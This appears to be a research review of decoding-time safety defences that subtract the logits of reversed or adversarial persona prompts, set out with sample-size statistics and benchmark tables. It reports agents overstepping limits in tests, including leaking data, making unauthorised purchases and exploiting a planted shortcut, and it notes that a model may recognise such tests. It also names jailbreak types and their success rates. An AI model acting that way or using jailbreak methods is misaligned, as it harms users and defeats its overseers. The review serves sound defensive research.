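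A model's record on one kind of failure doesn't predict its record on the other. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the model as much less likely than recent ones to act outside the boundaries it is given. But when Anthropic tested it as an agent without production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

There seems to be no published test of persona contrast on agents that exceed their instructions. The closest is Dong and colleagues' experiment with off-topic questions, which used an overly helpful assistant as the negative persona and had mixed results. That is still the right kind of persona to subtract, because an overeager agent is trying to finish its job. The usual reversed prompt describes an assistant that wants to break rules.

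OpenAI placed agents in simulated workplaces with ambiguous tasks, each of which had a safe way to finish, and counted unintended outcomes such as leaked data and unauthorised purchases. It then tested an ordinary instruction, a written policy explaining when to stop and ask the user for approval.

| Model | Bad outcomes without policy | With policy | Absolute gain | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
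| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 12.5 points | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 7.8 points | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 10.8 points | 57% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 0.4 points | 12% |

The policy removed more than half of the bad outcomes in the three older models but only about an eighth of them in Astra, so both measures of the gain were smaller for the better-trained model. Data leaks in Astra rose from 4.3% to 4.5%, which is probably noise. A reminder clearly doesn't fix Astra's remaining failures, and I expect the same problem to limit a method built from two prompts, although steering could in principle amplify a difference that an instruction alone barely produces.

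In some agent tests, Astra had no failures to reduce. In one, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises and planted a tempting shortcut in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI cautions that this result doesn't establish that Astra respects every boundary elsewhere. According to the same commentary on Astra, the model probably recognises such traps. If so, a steering experiment on these tests would start from a misleadingly low failure rate.

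### How many prompts a test needs

Low failure rates are hard to measure. Suppose a study gives an assistant 100 harmful requests and gets two harmful replies without steering and one with it. By the share measure, steering has removed half of the remaining harm. But the difference is a single reply, and the result would disappear if a judge rated that reply differently. Two failures in 100 are compatible with a true failure rate from about 0.2% to 7%, and one failure with a rate from about 0.03% to 5%.

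The usual formula for the number of prompts needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the true failure rates without and with steering. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. For failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, the formula gives about 4,700 prompts per condition. The table repeats the calculation for other baselines, assuming each time that steering halves the failure rate.

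| Failure rate without steering | With steering | Prompts per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 23,500 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| 8.5% | 4.25% | 515 |
| 20% | 10% | 200 |

Anthropic's test of Opus 4.1 used about 5,600 replies, enough to detect a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. That would have been far too few to detect a halving for a model like Opus 4.5, which fails about 0.2% of the time. A jailbreak test can detect a halving with a few hundred prompts because the initial failure rate is much higher.

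Researchers need fewer prompts if they give the same ones to both versions of the model and compare the replies in pairs. Only prompts where one version fails and the other doesn't then affect the result. If steering fixes half of a 1% failure rate and never turns a good reply into a bad one, about 1,600 prompts are enough for 80% power. Assuming that steering never spoils a good reply is optimistic, since subtracting a persona can also remove refusals, and each new failure offsets one that steering fixed.

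Testing more prompts won't correct a judge's systematic mistakes. If steering cut failures from 1% to 0.5%, but the judge wrongly marked 1% of harmless replies as harmful, the measured rates would be about 2% and 1.5%. The absolute reduction would still be about half a point, but the relative reduction would appear to be about 25% instead of 50%.

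## What did a reversed system prompt add to RLHF-trained models?

In the earliest direct test, the gains were mostly small and varied widely between models. Zhong and colleagues' method, reverse prompt contrastive decoding (ROSE), raised the scores of three RLHF-trained models on a multiple-choice safety test by 3.74, 0.64 and 0.06 percentage points. The team did not measure how often such models write harmful answers to ordinary harmful requests, with or without ROSE. In later jailbreak tests on newer models, ROSE stopped two-thirds of the otherwise successful attacks on one model and 6% on another.

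### What the study tested

Six of the models had only instruction tuning: Alpaca, Vicuna and Chinese-Alpaca, each with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Four also had RLHF: InternLM-chat (7 and 20 billion) and Qwen-chat (7 and 14 billion). Smaller experiments also tested Llama-2-chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, and Safety-LLaMA, whose makers mixed safety examples into its instruction data. No model had more than 20 billion parameters.

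Two of the safety tests were multiple choice. SafetyBench has 11,435 questions in Chinese and English on seven topics, from mental health to illegal activities. CValues is a Chinese benchmark, and the team used its 1,712 questions about responsible behaviour because its adversarial safety prompts had not been released. For written answers, the team used the 200 harmful questions in DangerousQA, 1,960 from HarmfulQA, 939 from Do-Not-Answer and the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest.

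The contrast strength α was 0.5 for written answers and 0.7 (a γ of about 2.3) for multiple choice. The 0.7 was chosen from a sweep using Alpaca-7B on CValues, so that model's gain on CValues may be slightly overstated. The other models' gains are less likely to be overstated for this reason.

The written answers were judged by gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT. In some tests it labelled each answer as harmful or harmless, and in others it chose between a steered answer and an unsteered one. On Alpaca's answers to DangerousQA, its verdicts were close to those of GPT-4 and, for the 7B model, to those of human raters. But Alpaca's failures are often blatant, so this check doesn't show how well the judge would handle the subtler failures of a well-trained assistant.

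### Four versions of Llama 2

The most useful experiment compares four 7-billion-parameter models that share the same pre-training because all are built on Llama 2. Each model answered the CValues questions with and without ROSE.

| Model | Correct without ROSE | With ROSE | Gain | Share of remaining errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base model | 56.48% | 63.03% | 6.55 points | 15% |
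| Alpaca (instruction tuning) | 68.81% | 72.49% | 3.68 points | 12% |
| Safety-LLaMA (with safety examples) | 72.55% | 74.53% | 1.98 points | 7% |
| Llama-2-chat (instruction tuning and RLHF) | 75.82% | 79.56% | 3.74 points | 15% |

As the baseline improves, the share drops from 15% to 7%, then returns to 15% for Llama-2-chat, the model with the most safety training. By this measure, ROSE was as useful on Llama-2-chat as on the base model, but its absolute gain was 43% smaller.

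Also, only the first three of the four models form a training sequence, with Safety-LLaMA adding safety examples to Alpaca's data. Both measures fall along that sequence. Llama-2-chat was trained separately from the same base model, using Meta's own instruction data. The rebound in the last row may come from RLHF or from the different data, and the experiment can't separate the two.

Chance may also explain some of the difference between the models' gains. Zhong and colleagues don't report how many individual answers changed. If ROSE changed whether a model was right on a tenth of the questions, each gain would have a 95% margin of error of about 1.5 points. Chance alone could then explain the difference between Safety-LLaMA's gain and Llama-2-chat's, but would be unlikely to explain the difference between the base model's and Llama-2-chat's.

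Alpaca scored 72.49% with ROSE and 72.55% with safety examples in its training data. Llama-2-chat scored higher than both without steering, and ROSE raised its score further. ROSE therefore helped an RLHF-trained model here, at least when the task was to recognise a responsible answer. The test did not measure whether the model would write one, and a model can pick the right option in a multiple-choice test but still give a harmful reply when a user asks for it.

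The setup may also have understated the effect of training. The paper describes one plain-text format for all models, with the system prompt followed by the user's instruction. Chat models normally learn their behaviour in their own format, and prompting them in a different one can weaken that behaviour. If that happened here, ROSE had more to correct in Llama-2-chat than it would have in normal use.

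### InternLM and Qwen

The other RLHF-trained models gained much less on CValues. InternLM-chat-7B went from 85.28% to 85.92%, or 11 more correct answers out of 1,712, and Qwen-chat-7B went from 89.19% to 89.25%, or one more. InternLM made about 4% fewer errors than before, and Qwen under 1% fewer.

A high baseline alone doesn't explain this. Alpaca-13B, which had no RLHF, started at 83.24%, only two points below InternLM-chat-7B, and gained 2.02 points. Chinese-Alpaca-7B started at 80.37% and gained 3.85 points, the largest gain of any instruction-tuned model on this test. These models made somewhat more errors than InternLM to begin with, but ROSE also removed a larger share of them (12% and 20%). That fits the idea that preference training can reduce the difference between a model's outputs under the two prompts, although the models also differ in many other ways, including how well they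 read Chinese.

SafetyBench gives a different picture.

| RLHF-trained model | Chinese questions, without → with ROSE | English questions, without → with ROSE |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM-chat-7B | 73.3% → 77.0% | 72.7% → 73.4% |
| InternLM-chat-20B | 80.0% → 81.2% | 78.0% → 79.0% |
| Qwen-chat-7B | 77.8% → 78.3% | 73.8% → 74.3% |
| Qwen-chat-14B | 82.8% → 83.2% | 80.8% → 81.2% |

InternLM-chat-7B, which gained almost nothing on CValues, gained the most of all ten models on SafetyBench's Chinese questions. Averaged over both languages, the four RLHF-trained models gained 1.05 points and the six instruction-tuned models gained 1.10. The RLHF-trained models made fewer errors to begin with, so ROSE removed a slightly larger share of them. On SafetyBench, then, ROSE helped neither group much, and there is no sign that RLHF makes it less useful.

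Qwen-chat-14B had the highest baseline, and ROSE raised its Chinese scores on some topics and lowered them on others. It gained 2.0 points on unfairness and bias and 1.4 on offensiveness, its two weakest topics, but lost 0.5 points on illegal activities and 0.7 on privacy and property.

One of the paper's baselines is also in doubt. In the main CValues comparison, Vicuna-7B scores 64.89% without ROSE and 67.82% with it. In another table, on the effect of the safe prompt, the same model with the same prompt scores 80.37%. This matches Chinese-Alpaca-7B's score in the main comparison, so it is probably a copying error. If it were right, ROSE would have lowered Vicuna's score by more than 12 points. The Llama 2 results don't depend on this number.

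### Does the subtracted persona have to be bad?

Zhong and colleagues compared four sets of logits to subtract from those Alpaca-7B produced with a safe system prompt. The first came from the same model with no system prompt. The second came from a prompt of random words, which described the assistant as a polka-dotted, acrobatic juggler. The third came from the safe prompt with its key words swapped for their opposites, and the fourth from the handwritten reversed prompt that became the default.

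| What was subtracted | CValues | SafetyBench, Chinese | SafetyBench, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.8% | 56.4% | 60.2% |
| No system prompt | 71.4% | 53.6% | 55.1% |
| Random words | 71.7% | 56.4% | 59.6% |
| Opposite words | 72.1% | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Handwritten reversal | 72.5% | 57.6% | 60.7% |

On CValues, subtracting the juggler prompt produced about four-fifths of the full gain. Most of the improvement therefore came from subtracting a prompt other than the safe one, whatever its content, and only a small part came from the bad persona. Subtracting an irrelevant prompt might amplify the influence of the safe prompt, or cancel a habit such as favouring the first option. The Llama 2 comparison was run on CValues, so this result makes it weaker evidence about negative personas.

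On SafetyBench, the content of the prompt mattered more. Only the handwritten reversal helped in both languages, and subtracting the model without a system prompt hurt performance considerably. The exact wording seems less important once the persona is bad, since all eight ChatGPT rewrites of the handwritten prompt beat ordinary decoding on CValues with Vicuna-7B.

ROSE raised Alpaca-7B's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by only 0.2 points and Vicuna-7B's by 0.1. Because the handwritten prompt also permits false answers, ROSE might help on any multiple-choice test by making wrong options more likely and then subtracting them, but gains this small suggest that it doesn't.

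### Written answers

Written answers show much larger gains, but Zhong and colleagues report absolute scores only for Alpaca. The DangerousQA and HarmfulQA scores below are harmless rates, and the XSTest scores measure how often the model properly refused unsafe prompts.

| Model and test | Safe prompt | Reversed prompt alone | ROSE | Gain | Share of remaining failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
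| Alpaca-7B, DangerousQA | 69.0% | 24.0% | 76.5% | 7.5 points | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B, HarmfulQA | 66.7% | 36.8% | 75.5% | 8.8 points | 26% |
| Alpaca-7B, XSTest | 76.5% | 63.0% | 88.0% | 11.5 points | 49% |
| Alpaca-13B, DangerousQA | 71.5% | 18.0% | 85.0% | 13.5 points | 47% |
| Alpaca-13B, HarmfulQA | 60.3% | 26.4% | 74.3% | 14.0 points | 35% |
| Alpaca-13B, XSTest | 74.5% | 47.0% | 85.5% | 11.0 points | 43% |

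Contrastive decoding removed a quarter to a half of Alpaca's failures, a reduction that would be valuable in any model. This is weak evidence of what happens after RLHF, because Alpaca had no preference training and failed on a quarter to two-fifths of these prompts even with the safe prompt.

Zhong and colleagues found a strong correlation on CValues between the harm a reversed prompt causes and the gain from subtracting it. The table above shows a looser relationship. The reversed prompt lowered Alpaca-7B's score by 45 points on DangerousQA and only 13.5 on XSTest, yet ROSE helped more on XSTest. The gain also depends on how close the safe-prompted model already is to refusing.

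A later experiment comes close to running the same check on an RLHF-trained model. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a system prompt that combined a fictional role with most of Zhong and colleagues' reversed text. Its refusal rate on harmful questions from the BeaverTails dataset fell from 91.4% to 63.3%. So a preference-trained model's negative persona is still noticeably less cautious than its normal one, although it refuses most harmful questions. Some of the drop may come from the role rather than the reversed text.

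### The jailbreak test

Zhong and colleagues thought Safety-LLaMA and Llama-2-chat were already too safe for ordinary harmful questions to show much effect from ROSE, so they put a widely used jailbreak prompt before every question from DangerousQA and Do-Not-Answer. They then asked ChatGPT whether each model's answers were better with or without ROSE. It chose the ROSE answers more often for both models.

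A win rate doesn't measure how often either version gave harmful help. The judge was instructed to consider the clarity, consistency and effectiveness of each refusal, so ROSE could win either by stopping a dangerous answer or by more politely refusing a request that the unsteered model had also refused. Without failure rates, readers can't calculate the absolute gain or the share of remaining harm removed. The study had no other test of written answers from an RLHF-trained model.

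The team also compared ROSE on Alpaca-7B with two other methods that need no retraining of the main model: self-correction, which prompts the model for safer answers, and the original two-model form of contrastive decoding, with the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama as the amateur. ROSE beat both on DangerousQA, Do-Not-Answer and CValues, but both were weak baselines. Alpaca-7B, a small model without preference training, may be bad at correcting itself. TinyLlama had learned from the same instruction data as Alpaca, so subtracting its predictions would mainly remove the faults of a small model. The result supports using a reversed prompt instead of a weaker model, but self-correction might do better in an RLHF-trained assistant.

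### Later tests on newer models

Researchers working on other defences have since used ROSE as a baseline. In *AdaSteer*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested ROSE with greedy decoding on three newer chat models and seven kinds of jailbreak, using GPT-4o to judge the replies. The table gives the percentage of attacks that failed, without and with ROSE.

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
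|---|---|---|---|
| AIM (role-play as an amoral character) | 57 → 100 | 92 → 99 | 6 → 7 |
| AutoDAN (prompts evolved by a genetic algorithm) | 30 → 83 | 47 → 52 | 31 → 50 |
| Cipher (encoded requests) | 0 → 51 | 0 → 8 | 0 → 25 |
| GCG (computer-optimised strings of tokens) | 60 → 94 | 88 → 86 | 90 → 100 |
| Jailbroken (disguises such as Base64 encoding) | 61 → 85 | 46 → 58 | 57 → 67 |
| Multilingual (less common languages) | 22 → 61 | 14 → 12 | 1 → 20 |
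| ReNeLLM (requests nested in another task) | 37 → 85 | 3 → 0 | 27 → 87 |
| Average | 38.1 → 79.9 | 41.4 → 45.0 | 30.3 → 50.9 |
| Share of successful attacks removed | 67% | 6% | 30% |

For Llama and Gemma, these gains are far larger than any that Zhong and colleagues found in RLHF-trained models. Jailbreaks had made all three models fail more than half the time, which left plenty of room for improvement. But ROSE barely helped Qwen2.5, which had failed about as often as Llama 3.1, so a high failure rate is not enough for ROSE to produce large gains.

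System prompts may simply have less influence on Qwen. In Dong and colleagues' weak-student experiment, the prompt barely lowered Qwen-2.5-14B's maths score but had a large effect on Llama-3.1-8B's. If a reversed prompt also has little effect on Qwen, the two predictions being contrasted are nearly identical, so subtracting one from the other changes little. This would also fit Qwen-chat-7B's gain of one question on CValues. The explanation is tentative because the evidence comes from different Qwen models on very different tasks.

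The large gains are hard to trust, partly because they are measured against an undefended model. Unless that model also had ROSE's safe prompt, the prompt may account for much of the improvement, as it did for Alpaca-7B.

ROSE also made ordinary answers much worse. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, a judge compared each defended model's answers with the undefended model's, so a 50% win rate means equal quality. ROSE won only 1% to 2.8% of these comparisons, although Zhong and colleagues had found that it improved AlpacaEval results for Alpaca and Vicuna. Self-CD, Shi and colleagues' method of subtracting a cautious persona, also had very low win rates, while the defences that alter a model's internal activations mostly kept theirs above 40%. Either subtracting logits badly damages these newer models or the team's implementation was faulty. In either case, some of the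 attacks that ROSE appeared to stop may have produced a useless answer instead of a refusal.

*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also lists ROSE as a baseline on the same three models. Its ROSE results match the earlier ones in every cell, so they are almost certainly copied and don't count as a second experiment. *TERM* does help correct a misprint in *AdaSteer*, which gives Llama's undefended score on the multilingual attack as 67. *TERM* gives 22, and only that figure fits the reported average. If 67 were correct, ROSE would have made that attack more successful.

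### Repairing worn-down safety training

Zhao, Hu and colleagues applied ROSE to a problem developers often face, in which further training for another purpose weakens a model's refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to play ten characters, including Stephen Hawking and Freddy Krueger, and averaged the results.

| Measure | Original model | After role-play training | With ROSE added |
|---|---|---|---|
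| Refusal of harmful requests | 95.1% | 73.0% | 94.5% |
| Resistance to five jailbreaks | 78.8% | 46.1% | 72.2% |
| Role-play score | 21.5 | 26.6 | 23.7 |

ROSE restored nearly all of the refusals and about four-fifths of the jailbreak resistance lost in role-play training. Resistance to the GCG attack returned to its original 90%, but resistance to AutoDAN, which had been complete before the training, rose only from 29.9% to 36.3%. ROSE also removed more than half of the improvement in role-play, as one would expect when the safe prompt describes a generic assistant.

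This is ROSE's best result on a preference-trained model's written answers, but the model had already lost some of its safety. The team did not run ROSE on the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the experiment doesn't show whether ROSE could have raised the refusal rate above 95.1%. The safe prompt may again account for some of the improvement.

Current models may have less to gain. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026), which proposes another decoding-time defence, reports that Qwen3 was already close to the maximum in several attack tests and that adding such defences helped little. The room for improvement depends on the attack, however. In Dang and colleagues' tests, undefended Qwen3-8B resisted 98% of GCG attacks and 95% of AutoDAN attacks, but only 42% of AIM and 10% of ReNeLLM attacks.

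The newer Qwen3.5-9B resisted an average of 94.6% of jailbreaks across all seven kinds, so a defence could add at most 5.4 points. The newer figures may not be comparable with the older ones. All three models in the table of jailbreaks scored 0 on the cipher attack, while all nine newer models that Dang and colleagues tested scored above 90, which suggests a change in the prompts or the judging as well as better training. No one appears to have published results for ROSE on Qwen3 or Qwen3.5.

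## Do optimised opposing prompts add more?

Optimised prompts worked better than handwritten ones in most models without preference training, but had almost nothing to improve in RLHF-trained models. Adversarial Contrastive Decoding (ACD), which Zhao and colleagues first posted in 2024, trains a pair of opposing prompts for each model. *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a revised version for the AAAI conference, added tests on two RLHF-trained models. These models gave about three harmful replies to 600 harmful requests without steering and none with ACD.

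### Training the two prompts

A model first turns each input token into an embedding, a list of several thousand numbers. A soft prompt is a system prompt in this numerical form. Researchers start from the embeddings of a handwritten prompt and adjust the numbers directly, without changing the model's weights. ACD trains one soft prompt to make the model refuse harmful requests and another to make it comply with them.

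The training data consists of 600 replies. ChatGPT wrote 100 harmless and 100 harmful instructions, and an uncensored version of Llama 2 answered each of them three times: under a handwritten safe prompt, under a reversed one and with no system prompt. ChatGPT then labelled each reply as a refusal or an acceptance. The team used the uncensored model because it refused and accepted harmful instructions in fairly balanced numbers, whereas a well-trained assistant would have accepted few.

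Training the safe prompt reduces the loss

L = −E_R[log P(yₜ)] − E_C[log(1 − P(yₜ))] − E_H[log P(yₜ)],

where P(yₜ) is the probability of token t in a stored reply, given the prompt in training, the instruction and the earlier tokens. Each E is an average over one group of replies. R contains refusals of harmful instructions, C contains compliant replies to harmful instructions, and H contains replies to harmless ones. The first term makes refusals more likely and the second makes compliance less likely. The third keeps the model answering harmless instructions. For the adversarial prompt, R and C change places and the third term stays the same.

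Both prompts share that third term, so they should produce nearly the same logits on harmless requests. With the team's setting of α = 0.5, greedy decoding would then mostly pick the same tokens as without steering.

Training took less than three minutes per model on one GPU. When Zhao and colleagues took the replies from an uncensored Llama 3 or from Guanaco instead, ACD's average harmless rate on the uncensored Llama 2 stayed between 94% and 95%. They concluded that the prompts had captured refusing and complying in general, rather than the wording of particular replies.

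Soft prompts can change a model's behaviour without visibly changing the wording. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) describes soft safety prompts that were trained without any contrast. When converted back to the nearest real tokens, they were almost identical to the handwritten prompts they started from. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that optimised embeddings turned back into the original words in every case, yet reliably moved the model towards safe replies. A developer therefore can't check a soft prompt by reading it and has to test what it does.

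### Three failures in 600 requests

Zhang and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three sets of plainly harmful requests. The table gives harmless rates under the handwritten safe prompt and then with ACD.

| Model | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 100% → 100% | 98% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 100% → 100% | 99% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

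If the team drew 100 requests from each set, as in its main experiment, each percentage point within a set is one reply. ACD removed 100% of the remaining harm, an absolute gain of half a percentage point. Both figures depend on how ChatGPT judged three replies. With zero failures in 300 requests, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, which is higher than either model's measured rate without steering.

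Zhang and colleagues write that ACD increased safety across all benchmarks, but in four of the six comparisons the unsteered model already had a perfect score. The optimised safe prompt might also have fixed all three replies without any subtraction.

Testing with jailbreaks would have left more room to measure an improvement in safety. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025), which proposes a different defence, reports that an undefended Llama-2-7B complied with none of AdvBench's plain requests, but one kind of jailbreak succeeded against it 20% of the time. Another kind succeeded about half the time against Llama-3.1-8B.

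### Seven models without preference training

ACD's large gains come from the main experiment, which used 100 requests from each of five test sets. The table compares ACD with ordinary decoding and two simpler contrasts, with results averaged over the five sets. Both simpler contrasts start with the model's logits under the handwritten safe prompt. One subtracts the same model's logits with no system prompt, and the other subtracts its logits under a handwritten reversed prompt.

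| Model | Safe prompt only | Subtracting no-prompt logits | Subtracting reversed-prompt logits | ACD | ACD's gain | Share of remaining harm removed by ACD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-uncensored-7B | 50.4% | 86.2% | 84.4% | 92.2% | 41.8 points | 84% |
| Llama-3-uncensored-8B | 72.0% | 91.2% | 85.6% | 98.6% | 26.6 points | 95% |
| Bloom-7B | 37.6% | 60.2% | 56.2% | 75.6% | 38.0 points | 61% |
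| Guanaco-7B | 72.6% | 81.4% | 83.0% | 92.2% | 19.6 points | 72% |
| Guanaco-13B | 78.6% | 85.2% | 88.6% | 94.0% | 15.4 points | 72% |
| Vicuna-13B | 92.2% | 97.6% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 5.0 points | 64% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 92.4% | 95.8% | 96.0% | 97.2% | 4.8 points | 63% |

(The paper gives Bloom's starting average as 41.6%, but its five scores average 37.6%.)

The absolute gain shrinks from about 42 points in the uncensored Llama 2 to about 5 in the two safest models. The share of failures that ACD removes varies much less, and is 63% even for Mistral. If ACD removed the same share of failures from an assistant that fails on 0.5% of plainly harmful requests, the absolute gain would be about 0.3 points.

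That projection assumes that preference-trained models respond to ACD as the tested models do, which the experiment can't show. Zhang and colleagues call Vicuna and Mistral "strong-aligned", but neither seems to have had preference training. Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, so it probably learned to refuse by imitating a preference-trained model. Mistral AI described the version tested, the first Mistral-7B-Instruct, as a simple fine-tune on public instruction data. The other five models had no preference training either. Bloom-7B is a base model without instruction tuning, and Guanaco learned from example conversations.

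About two-thirds of ACD's gain over the safe prompt alone required neither a bad persona nor optimisation. Averaged over the seven models, the safe prompt alone gave a harmless rate of about 71%. Subtracting the no-prompt logits raised this to 85%, and ACD raised it to 92%. Zhong and colleagues had similarly found that subtracting an irrelevant prompt produced most of ROSE's gain on CValues.

In the two safest models, optimisation added little or nothing. Vicuna failed on 39 of 500 requests with the safe prompt, 14 with ACD's optimised prompts and 12 with subtraction of the no-prompt logits. Mistral failed on 38 with the safe prompt, 20 with the handwritten reversed prompt and 14 with ACD. The differences between ACD and the unoptimised contrastive methods, two replies for Vicuna and six for Mistral, are too small to rank the methods.

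### How much the safe prompt does

Zhang and colleagues also swapped the prompts one at a time on the two uncensored models. The harmless rates below are averages over AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and HarmfulQA, calculated from the scores in their ablation and main results.

| Wanted prompt | Subtracted prompt | Llama-2-uncensored | Llama-3-uncensored |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Optimised adversarial | 17.3% | 17.3% |
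| Handwritten safe | Nothing subtracted | 46.3% | 72.3% |
| Handwritten safe | No system prompt | 87.7% | 91.0% |
| Handwritten safe | Handwritten reversed | 82.3% | 86.0% |
| Handwritten safe | Optimised adversarial | 83.7% | 90.3% |
| Optimised safe | No system prompt | 79.3% | 97.3% |
| Optimised safe | Handwritten reversed | 88.0% | 97.7% |
| Optimised safe | Optimised adversarial | 94.7% | 99.3% |

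Subtracting the adversarial persona barely helps without a safe prompt. On AdvBench alone, subtracting the persona from the unprompted uncensored Llama 2 led to harmless replies to 18% of requests. The rate was 52% with only the handwritten safe prompt, and 82% with both the prompt and the subtraction.

The refusal margin, which is the refusal logit minus the compliance logit, explains why. Suppose it is −3 for the unprompted model and −5 for the adversarial persona. At α = 0.5, the steered margin is −3 + 2.5 = −0.5, so greedy decoding still complies. If a safe prompt raised the −3 to −1, the steered margin would be +1.5 and the model would refuse.

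*Turning the Spell Around* (2025) supports this account with a different method, strengthening a safety direction inside the model. The uncensored Dolphin models refused too rarely for the researchers to find a usable direction, so they first added a safety system prompt to bring out refusals, then removed it for testing. One 3-billion-parameter model went from 50% safe replies to 86%. Uncensored models evidently keep some ability to refuse, but a prompt has to bring it out before another method can amplify it.

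A preference-trained model may not need a safe prompt, since its weights already favour refusal. Subtracting an adversarial persona from such a model, with no system prompt, might give a much better result than 17%. Zhang and colleagues ran this ablation only on uncensored models.

Optimising the safe prompt also mattered more than optimising the adversarial one. Replacing the handwritten safe prompt with an optimised one raised the two models' harmless rates by 11 and 9 points when the adversarial prompt was optimised. Replacing the handwritten reversed prompt with an optimised adversarial one raised them by about 7 and 2 points when the safe prompt was optimised. With a handwritten safe prompt, subtracting the optimised adversarial prompt's logits did slightly worse in both models than subtracting the no-prompt logits. Training the adversarial prompt clearly helped only when the safe prompt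 was also optimised, and mainly in Llama 2.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the optimised safe prompt by itself. Their chart shows it as safer than the handwritten prompt, but they don't give the numbers, which matter because a soft prompt used alone needs only one forward pass per token. *The Safety Operator* (2026) describes a newer way to optimise such a prompt. It strengthens the prompt's effect on the model's internal activations for harmful requests and penalises changes to them for harmless ones.

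### Other defences on uncensored models

The conference version also compares ACD with four other defences. Self-Reminder adds text reminding the model to behave responsibly, and In-Context Defense shows it examples of refusals. Safety tuning retrains the model on a mixture of ordinary and safety examples. SafeDecoding contrasts the model with a safety-tuned copy. The table averages harmless rates over the same three test sets.

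| Defence | Llama-2-uncensored | Llama-3-uncensored |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten safe prompt | 46.3% | 72.3% |
| Self-Reminder | 60.7% | 85.0% |
| In-Context Defense | 70.7% | 86.0% |
| SafeDecoding | 76.0% | 92.0% |
| Safety tuning | 83.7% | 93.7% |
| ACD | 94.7% | 99.3% |

ACD had the highest score on every test set for both models. Safety tuning came closest on average, and Zhang and colleagues argue that the ordinary examples it needs to prevent over-refusal also limit how safe it can make a model. Subtracting the no-prompt logits requires no training, and on Llama 2 it also beat safety tuning, with an average of 87.7%.

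This ranking may not hold for preference-trained assistants. A reminder can only trigger caution that the model has already learned, and an uncensored model has learned little. Zhang and colleagues explain SafeDecoding's results in a similar way, arguing that the safety-tuned copy of a weakly aligned model isn't safe enough to create a strong contrast. Both defences should work better in a model like Llama-2-chat, which has learned more caution.

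*Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (2025) reports less encouraging results for SafeDecoding in a separate test, which gave a DPO-trained model requests for adult content. SafeDecoding kept the model helpful but improved its safety only slightly. Self-Reminder improved safety but did not offer a better trade-off with helpfulness. However, the DPO training had apparently targeted helpfulness, so this model was not a safety-trained assistant either, and the test covered only one category of harm.

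### ACD against jailbreaks

Zhao and colleagues put AdvBench requests into two known jailbreak prompts and gave them to Mistral-7B-Instruct. Under one, ACD raised the harmless rate from 21% to 75%, removing 68% of the harmful replies. Under the other, it raised the rate from 44% to 96%, removing 93%. Without a jailbreak, ACD raised the rate on AdvBench from 83% to 96%, removing 76% of the harmful replies.

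The absolute gain was therefore about four times as large under attack (54 and 52 points, compared with 13), while the share of failures removed was roughly similar. We would expect this if the jailbreaks mainly produced more failures for ACD to correct.

Zhao and colleagues explain the result by calling the adversarial prompt a kind of jailbreak, so subtracting it removes some of what an attack adds. Under the margin rule, that would require the adversarial persona to favour compliance more than twice as strongly as the jailbroken safe persona does. But the optimised safe prompt may also have resisted the attacks better than the handwritten one, and the test doesn't separate the two effects.

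Mistral's lack of preference training limits what the result says about trained assistants. Both attacks were also fixed texts from before ACD existed.

### PromptCD

Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *PromptCD*, returned to handwritten prompts and tested them on newer models. Their method subtracts log-probabilities instead of logits, which makes no difference after softmax. Its contrast strength, which they call γ, is equivalent to α = 0.5 here. The method also restores the filter from the original contrastive decoding, which removes tokens that are unlikely under the positive prompt.

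Bi and colleagues tested safety with SafeEdit, which has 1,350 test cases in nine categories, such as physical harm and privacy breaches. Each case pairs a harmful question with an adversarial prompt, and a trained classifier labels the replies as safe or unsafe. They also tested the harmful questions alone. The table gives the percentage of safe replies without and with PromptCD.

| Model | With adversarial prompts | Share of failures removed | Harmful questions alone | Share of failures removed |
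|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 40.6% → 96.7% | 94% | 77.0% → 98.7% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.2% → 95.3% | 95% | 54.8% → 93.0% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.6% → 76.0% | 71% | 72.6% → 88.9% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 9.9% → 38.7% | 32% | 34.4% → 86.7% | 80% |

Bi and colleagues don't discuss how these models were trained, but Meta and Alibaba have described preference training for the three they made. Mistral AI describes its model only as instruction-tuned. When the models were attacked, PromptCD helped the preference-trained ones most, with absolute gains of 56 to 83 points compared with 29 for Mistral. If these figures are right, PromptCD can still produce large gains in preference-trained models when attacks make them fail often.

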